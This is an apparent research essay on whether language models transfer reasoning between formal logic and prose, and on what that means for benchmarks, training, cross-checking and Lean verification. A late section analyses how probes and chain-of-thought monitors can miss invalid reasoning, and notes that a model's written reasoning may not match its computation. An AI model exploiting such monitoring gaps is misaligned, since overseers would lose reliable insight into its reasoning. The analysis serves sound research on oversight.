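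A low similarity score is more informative when compared with the score for mismatched pairs. In the example, the matched pair scores 0.1, while "Mo is a wug" in prose and "Mo is a fep" in logic score −0.1. Both scores are close to zero, but the difference between them shows that the activations share information about Mo. Researchers who report separate representations could check for such shared information by comparing each prose problem with its own formal version and with formal versions that differ by one fact.

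### Four combinations of representation and transfer

It is tempting to treat weak transfer as evidence of separate representations, and strong transfer as evidence of shared ones. But training can change the parts of a model that read the problem or write the answer as well as the part that reasons, so all four combinations are possible:

| Representations | Transfer | A mechanism that would produce this |
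|---|---|---|
| Shared | Strong | Training improves a deduction step that both versions use |
| Shared | Weak | Training improves only how the model reads or writes formal notation |
| Separate | Strong | Training improves the formal machinery, and a route takes prose problems there |
| Separate | Weak | Training improves one of two independent copies |

Language models could quite plausibly use shared representations for formal and natural-language problems and still show weak transfer between them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models with a formal language chosen to be new to them, and the models could often plan proofs that they couldn't write correctly in that language. Practice with its syntax could greatly improve a model's formal proofs without helping it with prose, which doesn't require that syntax. The planning problems that Lin and colleagues used are another possible case, since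 a model may fail to recognise that a question about the shortest time calls for the longest path.

Transfer can be weak even when training concerns the reasoning itself. Suppose the numbers specific to each form also record the fact about Mo. The logic version then gives (1, 0, 3) if Mo is a wug and (−1, 0, −3) if Mo is a fep, while the prose version gives (1, 3, 0) and (−1, −3, 0). A researcher trains a new output on the logic versions alone. The output's score is the sum of the three numbers, each multiplied by its own adjustable weight.

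If the weights start at zero, ordinary gradient training changes them in proportion to the activations. They become (c, 0, 3c), where c grows as training continues. The scores for a wug are then

logic: 1 × c + 0 × 0 + 3 × 3c = 10c

prose: 1 × c + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3c = c

The prose version gets only a tenth of the signal, although the first number means the same thing in both. Training relied mainly on the third number because it varied more. The prose score still has the right sign, so it would give the right answer on its own, but in a real model other influences could easily outweigh it.

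In the earlier version of the example, where the 3 stays the same for wugs and feps, each wug raises the third weight during training and each fep lowers it by the same amount, so it stays at zero. The weights become (c, 0, 0), and the output works equally well for prose and logic. The cosine similarity between matched problems is 0.1 in both versions, but the signal carries over completely in this version and by only a tenth in the other. Researchers therefore can't infer the amount of transfer from similarity, or the presence of a shared component from transfer.

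A good route from prose to the formal machinery should produce strong transfer, at least from formal problems to prose, even when the representations are separate. Suppose the route correctly sends 60% of prose problems to the formal machinery, and training on formal problems raises the machinery's accuracy from 70% to 90%. Ignoring lucky guesses, accuracy on prose should rise from 42% to 54%, a gain of 12 points compared with 20 on formal problems.

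It is therefore surprising that *Reasoning Compartmentalization* found only limited transfer from formal to prose problems, even though prose problems were better routed to the components that handle formal ones. One possible explanation is that the later training mostly improved how the models process formal notation, a step that prose problems skip. Another is that formal training changed the representations those components use, while prose problems were still converted into the old ones.

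Researchers could test the second explanation by training a model to translate, then on formal problems, then briefly on translation again. If this refresher sharply improved accuracy on prose, and helped much less in a model that had skipped the formal training, the first model had learned something from the formal problems that its earlier way of translating couldn't use. The delayed benefit of graph training in Lin and colleagues' experiments gives some reason to expect this result.

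## What weak transfer implies for benchmark scores, training and cross-checking

Whatever its cause inside the model, weak transfer between formal and prose problems affects how much we should trust benchmark scores, reports of new training methods, and answers we would like to check. Most people who rely on language models see these rather than the model's activations.

### Reporting results on matched pairs

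Suppose an insurer wants a model that can apply the rules in its policies, which are written in prose, and picks the one with the highest score on first-order logic problems. This makes sense only if models that do better on logic also do better on prose, and if whatever raised the chosen model's logic score also raised its prose score.

Models with similar scores in one form can differ widely in the other. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, had five models answer the same prose problems, once with chain of thought and once by translating the whole problem into first-order logic for a theorem prover to do the deduction. On ProofWriter, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 95.6% and 94.7% with the prover, but 87.1% and 72.9% with chain of thought. The second assumption fails when a developer has trained a model on the notation in the test. Lin and colleagues raised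 scores on graphs this way without reliably raising them on prose.

An evaluator should therefore test matched pairs and report accuracy in each form, along with the share of pairs that the model solves in both. In this invented example, three models each solve 85 of 100 formal problems and 80 of the matching prose problems:

| Model | Solved in both forms | Formal only | Prose only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
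| A | 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 68 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 65 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

The models have the same average scores, but they differ in how often they solve the prose version of a formal problem they have solved. Model A does so 94% of the time (80 ÷ 85). For model B the figure is 80%, the same as its overall accuracy on prose, so its success on a formal problem doesn't help predict whether it will solve the prose version. For model C the figure is 76%, so it is slightly less likely to solve the prose version of a problem if it has solved the formal one.

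If the questions have yes-or-no answers, a model that guesses every time will answer both forms correctly in about 25% of pairs, so the evaluator should also report the score expected from guessing.

The pairs also help show whether the five-point gap between forms could be luck. McNemar's test, which Canoğlu and Qara use to compare methods, ignores pairs with the same result in both forms and gives the probability that coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. For model A, all five remaining pairs favour the formal version, and the probability of a split that uneven in either direction is about 6%. For model B, the remaining pairs split 17 to 12, and the probability is 46%. The same gap is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference in model A than in model B.

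### How far gains from checkable tasks spread

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, code and puzzles. If what a model learns from these tasks applies only to problems in the same form, rising scores will overstate how much it has improved at reasoning in prose.

However, most of the relevant research, like the puzzle studies described earlier, measures how gains spread between subjects rather than between formal and natural-language problems, because the mathematics problems in common training sets are already mostly in prose.

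Gains from training in one subject spread to others, though a single benchmark can make them look larger than they are. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. On four benchmarks in science, code, planning and medicine, the individual scores average about 30% before training and 51% after.

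Two-thirds of this second gain came from the planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Two copies of the model, both trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, scored about 69% on that benchmark, so the original model may have failed partly because it didn't give its answers in a usable form. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 9.5 points.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index, the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. They report an index of about 80% for this model, but it would be about 15% without the planning benchmark.

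*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) helps separate gains in answer formatting from gains in reasoning. It describes reinforcement learning in which symbolic programs check a model's counterexamples to mathematical claims. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where the original model already formatted its answers correctly, accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while imitation training alone gave no improvement. GSM8K's problems are in prose, so this is some evidence that practice with symbolic checkers can improve prose reasoning, but by much less than the MATH-500 result suggests.

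Training on puzzles can also improve mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil and Karuvally (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This measure counts a problem as solved even if the model succeeds only once, so it matters less to someone who asks a question a single time.

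Other experiments found that training lowered scores on some tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9.1% to as much as 24.1%, but one of the trained models fell from 67.5% to 29.6% on code. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), mathematics scores kept rising during training while scores in other domains stayed slightly below their starting levels. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse.

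### Why the spread is uneven

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these differences by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. They prove a result about a simplified model whose representations stay fixed while training changes which strategy it chooses. For one training problem and two possible strategies, the result amounts to

new odds on the test problem = old odds on the test problem × Fᶜ

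Here F is the factor by which training raised the odds of choosing the strategy on the training problem, and c is the overlap between the model's representations of the two problems. If the representations have the same length, c is their cosine similarity.

Suppose a model given a scheduling problem in prose traces the slowest chain of steps 20% of the time and otherwise adds up all the times, so the odds of tracing are 1 to 4. Suppose also that training on the graph version multiplies the odds of tracing on graphs by 100. If the overlap is 1, the odds on prose also rise a hundredfold, to 25 to 1, and the model traces the chain 96% of the time. If the overlap is 0.1, the odds on prose rise by a factor of only 100^0.1, or about 1.6, and the model traces the chain 28% of the time. More training on graphs could eventually make up for a small overlap, but with an overlap of zero nothing would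 carry over to prose.

More overlap does more harm if training favours a strategy that fails on the new task. Training sometimes favours strategies that are poor even on the original task. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on activity scheduling and on finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and found that scores often rose because the models relied more on superficial shortcuts.

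*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) examines models trained on synthetic tasks and then tested on mathematics. The models seemed to transfer a tendency to work with a problem's structure, but still needed training in mathematics to carry out the steps accurately.

### Broad mixtures and a later prose stage

Developers can reply that they train on broad mixtures of data, not just checkable tasks, and that they can add a stage of training on ordinary language afterwards. The evidence supports much of this reply.

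Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per stage. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For open-ended chat, a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences, scored the whole response. They tested the copies on mathematics (MATH500), on code (HumanEval), and on open-ended requests (Arena-Hard), where a judge model compared each response with one from an older version of GPT-4:

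| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 84.8 | 80.3 |

A model trained on mathematics scored 15 points lower on open-ended requests than one trained on chat. Mixing chat data into the mathematics training removed most of this gap. Training on mathematics first and then on chat removed all of it without reducing the gain in mathematics, though that model trained for twice as long. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended requests, the model trained in two stages closed only part of the gap, scoring 48.8% compared with 61.2% for the model trained only on chat.

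Chat training raised mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did, even though it didn't involve checking answers. Much of the improvement from training on tasks with checkable answers may therefore come from drawing out abilities the model already had, which many kinds of training can do.

A broad training mixture still has to include the right domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science benefit easily from training in other domains, whereas logic, simulation and questions about tables need training data of their own. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, and the other three are rarer.

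None of these results compares the same problem in two forms. Lin and colleagues made that comparison in their two-stage training experiments. In addition to the planning results described earlier, models trained on code and then prose scored 43.5% on mathematics in prose, against 38.5% for models trained on prose alone. There was no benefit in physics (55.0% against 55.5%). A developer who adds a prose stage therefore has good reason to expect better prose reasoning, but needs to test on prose to find out how much better.

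### When a prose answer and a formal answer agree

If a model makes different mistakes on formal and natural-language versions of a problem, a user could ask it to solve both versions and trust the answer when the two agree. How well this works depends on how often both answers are wrong on the same problem.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy in prose and 85% in formal notation. If the errors are independent, both answers are right 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.85) and both are wrong 3% of the time (0.20 × 0.15). The two answers therefore agree 71% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 95.8% of the time (68 ÷ 71).

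Now suppose that every formal error is also a prose error. Both answers are right 80% of the time and both are wrong 15% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 80 ÷ 95 = 84.2% of the time. Always trusting the formal answer is slightly better, at 85%, because the formal answer is right whenever the two disagree. The two answers also agree more often than before (95% of the time instead of 71%), so the check seems more reassuring even though it is less useful.

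These are models B and A from the invented table, and the general formula is

accuracy when they agree = (p + f − 1 + b) ÷ (p + f − 1 + 2b)

where p and f are the accuracies in prose and formal notation, and b is the share of problems that the model gets wrong in both. An evaluator who reports results on matched pairs therefore also gives users what they need to judge the check.

Agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, but two wrong calculations may give different numbers. If the wrong answers in the second example matched only a fifth of the time, the shared answer would be right in 80 ÷ 83 = 96.4% of cases.

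A model's errors on formal and natural-language problems can be correlated even if it represents the two separately, because it learns both representations from the same training data. If that data often treats "if P then Q" and "Q" as proof of P, the model could learn the mistake once from sentences and again from symbols. Errors can also coincide because some problems are hard in any form.

### How much the errors overlap

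Totals published by Canoğlu and Qara make it possible to work out the overlap on three sets of problems. The prose answer here is the model's verdict after writing an argument in ordinary sentences, and the formal answer comes from the theorem prover. The counts combine all five models:

| Problems | Both right | Formal only | Prose only | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
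| FOLIO | 641 | 64 | 108 | 97 | 36 |
| ProverQA | 594 | 157 | 88 | 211 | 105 |
| ProofWriter | 978 | 115 | 5 | 27 | 4 |

The two answers were both wrong on the same problem two to seven times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When the two answers agreed on FOLIO, the shared answer would be right about 94% of the time if errors were independent, but the counts show only that it was right at least 87% of the time. On ProverQA, the corresponding figures are 82% and 74%, while the formal answer alone was right 71.5% of the time. The shared answers could be right more often than these minimums of 87% and 74%, because the problems allow "true", "false" and "uncertain", so two wrong answers may differ.

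They probably differed rarely, though, because both methods tend to fail in the same direction. A model that stops reasoning too early answers "uncertain", and so does a prover when the translation left out a premise it needs. On FOLIO and ProverQA, both methods were right only 49 to 72% of the time when they answered "uncertain", compared with at least 82% when they answered "true" or "false". Agreement on "uncertain" therefore deserves much less trust than agreement on a definite answer.

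This overlap appeared even though the model contributed only the translation to the formal answer. A model that also did the formal deduction would have more opportunities to repeat its errors.

Even a model's translation of a problem into formal language may contain its prose answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that models asked only to translate a problem often solve it first, and that some of their programs contain the result. These programs were about as accurate as the others, so the behavior does no visible harm unless someone uses the program to check the prose answer. Removing the behavior did not lower accuracy either, so a more independent check may be possible with little loss of accuracy. Models solved the problem first more often when writing Python than when writing languages in which they only state facts and constraints.

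### What combining the two forms adds

A system can also use one form to fill gaps left by the other. Canoğlu and Qara built such a system in three steps:

1. The model writes an argument in sentences and gives a verdict.
2. It translates each step of the argument separately into first-order logic, and the prover keeps the steps it can verify.
3. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the verified steps.

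They compared this system with chain of thought, with a single translation of the whole problem, and with LINC, an earlier method that makes several translations and takes a majority vote. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Problems | Prose alone | Formal alone | Repeated formal (LINC) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 65.0 | 71.5 | 64.8 | 78.8 |
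| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 |

The combination scored at least seven points higher than either form alone on FOLIO and ProverQA, but no higher than logic alone on ProofWriter, where translation is easy. Perfect selection between the two answers in the overlap table would reach about 89% on FOLIO and 80% on ProverQA, and the combination comes close to both figures.

Most of the gain came from giving the prover a second attempt at problems the model had left uncertain. The prover corrected 326 wrong verdicts and changed 19 right ones to wrong. When Canoğlu and Qara also let it overrule definite verdicts, it changed very few of them and did slightly more harm than good.

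Logic-LM, a simpler combination, was less effective. It uses a formal solution when the program runs and chain of thought when it doesn't, and it scored 83.1% on FOLIO and 73.9% on ProverQA.

The comparison with LINC favours combining formal and prose reasoning over repeating one of them, but it lacks a control that samples repeatedly in prose, which might also have resolved many uncertain verdicts. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to testing this. One model wrote eight prose solutions to each problem, a second translated each question and answer into a Lean statement, and a third tried to prove the statement. *FANS* then used the proofs to help choose among the eight answers.

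Adding Lean proofs raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 33.8% with a majority vote to 36.4%, or 13 more problems out of 500. For two stronger models, the baseline was a reward model that picked the best answer. Adding the proofs raised their accuracy from 62.6% to 63.8% and from 80.8% to 81.8%, or only six and five more problems. Yao and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 8.33% over the reward model on competition problems, but this is a relative gain, equal to one more problem out of 40.

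The reward model also helped Mistral-7B far more than Lean did, raising accuracy to 45.8%. Adding Lean brought this to 46.4%. Formal proofs may still be useful because users can check them, but in these experiments they improved accuracy only slightly over a good reward model for prose solutions.

Two attempts in the *same* form can also solve different problems. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) compares two prompts that both ask a model to write equations before solving a problem. GPT-5 scored 64.0% with each prompt on 200 finance problems, but it solved 69.5% of them with at least one of the two. Researchers need to subtract the gain from a second attempt in the same form before crediting the rest to a change of form.

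Combining natural and formal language is most likely to help when the deduction is too long for the model but the translation is manageable. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that solvers helped significantly on logic-grid puzzles and a harder version of GSM8K, while chain of thought was effective for shallow deductions. Jiang and colleagues found that the best form also depends on the task.

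A fair test would give every method the same computing budget, for example ten prose solutions, ten formal ones or five of each. If the mixed set did better than ten solutions written in a single form from varied prompts, the gain would come from the change of form and not just from variety.

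## What weak transfer implies for trusting a model's stated reasoning

A program can check a formal proof step by step, but not an argument in ordinary sentences. A cautious user might have a model restate its prose argument in logic or in Lean, and trust the prose if the formal version passes. If skill at formal reasoning carried over fully to prose, a good formal proof would itself be some evidence that the model reasons well in prose. When transfer is weak, the user has to rely on the translation between the two being accurate.

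### From a prose question to a checked proof

Suppose the insurer from the previous section asks a model about a customer's policy:

> Only policies from before June cover floods. Ann's policy is from before June. Does it cover floods?

The right answer is that we can't tell. The first sentence rules out newer policies, but it doesn't promise that every older one covers floods. Now suppose the model overlooks "only" when it translates this sentence into first-order logic:

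> Correct: ∀x (CoversFloods(x) → BeforeJune(x))
>
> Without "only": ∀x (BeforeJune(x) → CoversFloods(x))

If a stands for Ann's policy, the second formula and BeforeJune(a) give CoversFloods(a) by modus ponens. The proof is valid and the answer is wrong:

| Step | What happens | Does the checker cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prose problem | The insurer asks about Ann's policy | No |
| Translation into logic | The model drops "only" | No |
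| Formal proof | The model derives CoversFloods(a) | Yes |
| Check | The program accepts the proof | Not applicable, but the program could have bugs |
| Translation back | The model writes "Ann's policy covers floods" | No |

Some translation errors come to light when someone tries to prove the translated statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false and so can't be proved.

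An error that weakens a theorem is harder to notice. If the translation of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, a model could prove the weaker statement with an argument that Fermat knew, and the checker would accept the proof.

Even a perfect translation of the problem leaves the model's prose argument unchecked. Suppose a model correctly answers that Mo is a dax, but its stated reason is that most animals are daxes. A theorem prover that receives only the premises and the question will find its own proof, which confirms the answer but not the reason. Checking the reason requires translating each step of the argument, as Canoğlu and Qara's combined system does.

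### How accurately models translate sentences into logic

Published estimates of translation accuracy differ a lot, and *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that faulty tests have made models look worse than they are. It compares two earlier evaluations of GPT-4: the FOLIO paper put the model's accuracy at about 52%, while the paper introducing MALLS, a set of sentences and formulas written by GPT-4 itself, seemed to put it at around 80%.

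The FOLIO figure is the share of whole problems for which the translated formulas give the right verdict, so one mistranslated sentence can count as much as six. A typical FOLIO problem has about five premises and a conclusion. If any error made the verdict wrong, a model that translated 90% of sentences correctly would get only 53% of problems right (0.9⁶). The MALLS score is too lenient in one respect, because a formula can get full marks even if it has "some" in place of "every".

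Brunello and colleagues instead scored each sentence separately. They gave the model a vocabulary, such as cat(x) for "x is a cat", and used a solver to check whether its formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. One set of sentences came from a collection of students' answers to exercises in a logic textbook, whose files had never been public. The other came from FOLIO. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

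| Model | Student exercises | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 | 74 |

Some of the errors on FOLIO are in the reference formulas. For "Some musicians love music", the reference is ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if anything exists that isn't a musician. o3-mini correctly wrote "and" instead of "if … then". GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini both failed on every attempt at 302 of the 1,565 FOLIO sentences, and Brunello and colleagues found that the reference was wrong for 93 of these. Correcting those references could raise o3-mini's score to about 86%.

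The models could also recognise a good translation. In one task, they picked the formula closest in meaning to a sentence from up to nine candidates, most of which differed from the right one by a single change, such as "every" to "some". o3-mini chose correctly 95% of the time on FOLIO and essentially always on the student exercises. It did about equally well when a program translated the candidates back into English.

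These results support the claim that models translate single sentences better than the lower estimates suggested. They probably understate current models' accuracy, since the prompts contained no worked examples and much stronger models have appeared since. But a user usually needs a whole argument translated. If errors are independent, a model that translates 94% of sentences correctly will translate a six-sentence argument without error 69% of the time, and one that translates 80% correctly will do so only 26% of the time. Not every error changes the verdict, so the final answer will be right more often than these figures suggest.

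The vocabulary is a bigger limitation. Brunello and colleagues divide translation into choosing the vocabulary and writing the formula, but tested only the second. In Ann's case, the model would also have to decide whether a burst water main counts as a flood. A wrong choice would change the problem even if every quantifier and connective were correct, and a solver could not detect the error by comparing formulas that use the same word.

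### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research mathematics tests the same chain on a far larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors.

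Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a smaller set of results with more complete checking. Each of the ten results had a formal proof that a machine could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In the October release, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to repository data reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

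The warning soon proved justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to repair proofs and correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

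None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Lean catches sign errors, but the withdrawals add little evidence about how much safer the formalised results are. A single error caused all three failures, and more than half of the collection had no Lean proof, so a randomly chosen manuscript with an error would more likely than not have lacked one anyway.

A manuscript with Lean code may still lack a checked proof of its main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily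 assume that it did.

This 13% isn't an error rate for translation into Lean, since some of the formalisations were probably unfinished. For the other theorems, someone still has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper. According to Xena, this is usually but not always easy for a mathematician who knows Lean. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library. People have checked Mathlib carefully, but they would have to check these new definitions too.

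A successful proof can be evidence that such definitions are right. Xena discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every building block of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. But if a mistake left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. A mistake that added something to the list could go unnoticed, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

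Experts have checked only some of the manuscripts by reading them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formally verified proof. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

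### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Some of OpenAI's other results show that a formal proof can be correct without supporting the text that accompanies it. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

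If Hansen is right, a reader can trust that the problem has a solution even if they can't trust the paper's argument for it. The mismatch between the paper and the code hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because that step may not appear in the code.

Errors can also arise when a formal result is described in prose. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which does not meet the official problem description unless the proof also establishes further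 properties of the theory. If this criticism is correct, the announcement could be misleading even with a flawless formal proof. Running the checker again would not settle the dispute, which is over what the theorem means.

### Moving probes and interventions between forms

Researchers can also judge a model's reasoning by looking at its activations instead of its text. Yuan and Su point out that if models reason in a subspace that is independent of form, safety interventions found in one form should transfer to others. This would be useful because a proof checker can label millions of formal steps as valid or invalid, whereas people have to judge steps in prose. Researchers could train a probe on formal proofs to detect when a model is about to take an invalid step, then use it to monitor the model when it reasons in prose.

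Compartmentalization predicts that the probe would fail on prose, because it would read directions the model doesn't use there. With routing, the probe could work, but only in layers after the model has begun processing the prose with the mechanisms it uses for formal problems, so a failed test at one layer would not show that the probe is useless at every layer.

A probe might also fail for a much simpler reason. Suppose it gives a score to each step and flags any step that scores above 3:

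| | Valid step | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2 | 4 |
| Prose | 0 | 2 |

The probe separates valid from invalid steps equally well in both forms, but it never flags a step in prose, so a user might assume that the prose reasoning is sound. If half of the steps in each form are valid, subtracting each form's average score (3 for logic and 1 for prose) fixes this without labels for the prose. Researchers who test a probe on a new form should report both how well it ranks the steps and how often it flags them at its original threshold.

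Yuan and Su come close to a direct test with their probes for reasoning concepts, which identified the concept in a new form 33 to 60% of the time. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points when the probes used only the ten-dimensional subspace. However, they found this subspace using labelled examples from all six forms, which researchers trying to avoid labelling prose would not have. Also, detecting that a text concerns modus ponens does not show whether the model has applied it correctly.

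They also measured how evenly each neuron responds to the six forms. For each neuron, they calculated what share p of its average activity came from each form, then computed the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

This measure is highest when all the shares are equal. The percentage of neurons above the 90th percentile peaked at 20 to 23% in the middle layers. If that percentile was calculated across all layers, 10% of neurons would exceed it by definition, so the result would mean that even responses are about twice as common in the middle layers as overall, not that a fifth of the neurons ignore form. A neuron could also be equally active in prose and code while doing something different in each.

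"Formal" may not be the right category for predicting where a probe will work. When Yuan and Su put activations from Python into mathematical texts, only 14 to 35% of the top predicted tokens stayed the same, compared with 65 to 73% for activations from English. Token overlap is a poor measure of shared reasoning, as discussed earlier, but this result is still a reason not to assume that a probe trained on code will work on equations.

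Some interventions may transfer better than others. In Riemenschneider and Frank's toy model, deleting the subspace for one invented language ruined addition in the other, even though the two languages' activations for the same answer were unrelated. An intervention that removes an ability could therefore carry over between forms even when a probe or steering vector does not. A steering vector that pushed the model towards one answer in the first language could even push it towards a different answer in the second.

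The most encouraging evidence from real models is in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, where patching neurons between symbols, word problems and code corrected most wrong answers. Fang and colleagues took their steering directions from prose activations. A stronger test would compute a steering vector from symbolic proofs alone, apply it to prose, and compare its effect with that of an equally large vector computed from prose. The result could be a ratio, like the transfer ratio for training.

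### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

A model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer. Lin and colleagues' graph-trained model restated ordering rules that it then ignored. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, models asked only to translate a problem often solved it first. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when evaluating them separately.

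These experiments show that a model can write a rule without applying it, and that its text may not show what kind of processing it did. They don't show that separate representations of prose and formal notation cause this. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models, for example, contradicted themselves even when using only formal notation.

Separate representations could still add to the problem. If a model solves an equation with one mechanism and explains the solution in English with another, the explanation may describe how people usually solve such equations instead of what the model did. This is inferred from compartmentalization and has not been established. Researchers could test it by altering an activation that the model uses while solving the equation, and keeping the written solution the same so that the model can't read the change from it. They could then check whether the model's English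 explanation changes accordingly.

Brunello and colleagues suggest that automatic translation into logic could help people monitor a model's chain of thought as the model writes it. Such a monitor could usefully catch invalid steps. But even if every step is valid, the model may have reached its answer in another way, so formal checking can't establish that the written argument is the reasoning the model used.

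Readers often don't see the chain of thought. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of results, according to Free Press Journal. For the rest, readers have only a manuscript, which gives the finished argument but doesn't record how the model found it.

### When a reliable translation is enough

People also translate between forms. Few of us would distrust an engineer for using different parts of her brain to read a specification and to solve an equation, as long as she writes down the right equation. Similarly, a model with entirely separate representations could be trustworthy if it translated accurately and a checker handled the rest.

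Human translators make mistakes too. Experts wrote FOLIO's formulas, yet Brunello and colleagues cite an estimate that about 11% of its original validation set contains errors. It would be unfair to reject a model's translations for an error rate we accept from people.

Mathematics provides the best examples of this approach. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how a mathematician uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers. He can judge the translation well because he knows what he meant to prove. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. No person could read all the code, but the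 hypothesis takes only a sentence to state, so people can concentrate on whether the code states it correctly.

The checker is also easier to trust than the model. Lean has had bugs, including one that could have let through a false proof, but programmers have written versions of its core in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The translation has no comparable safeguard, because two language models may well misread a sentence in the same way.

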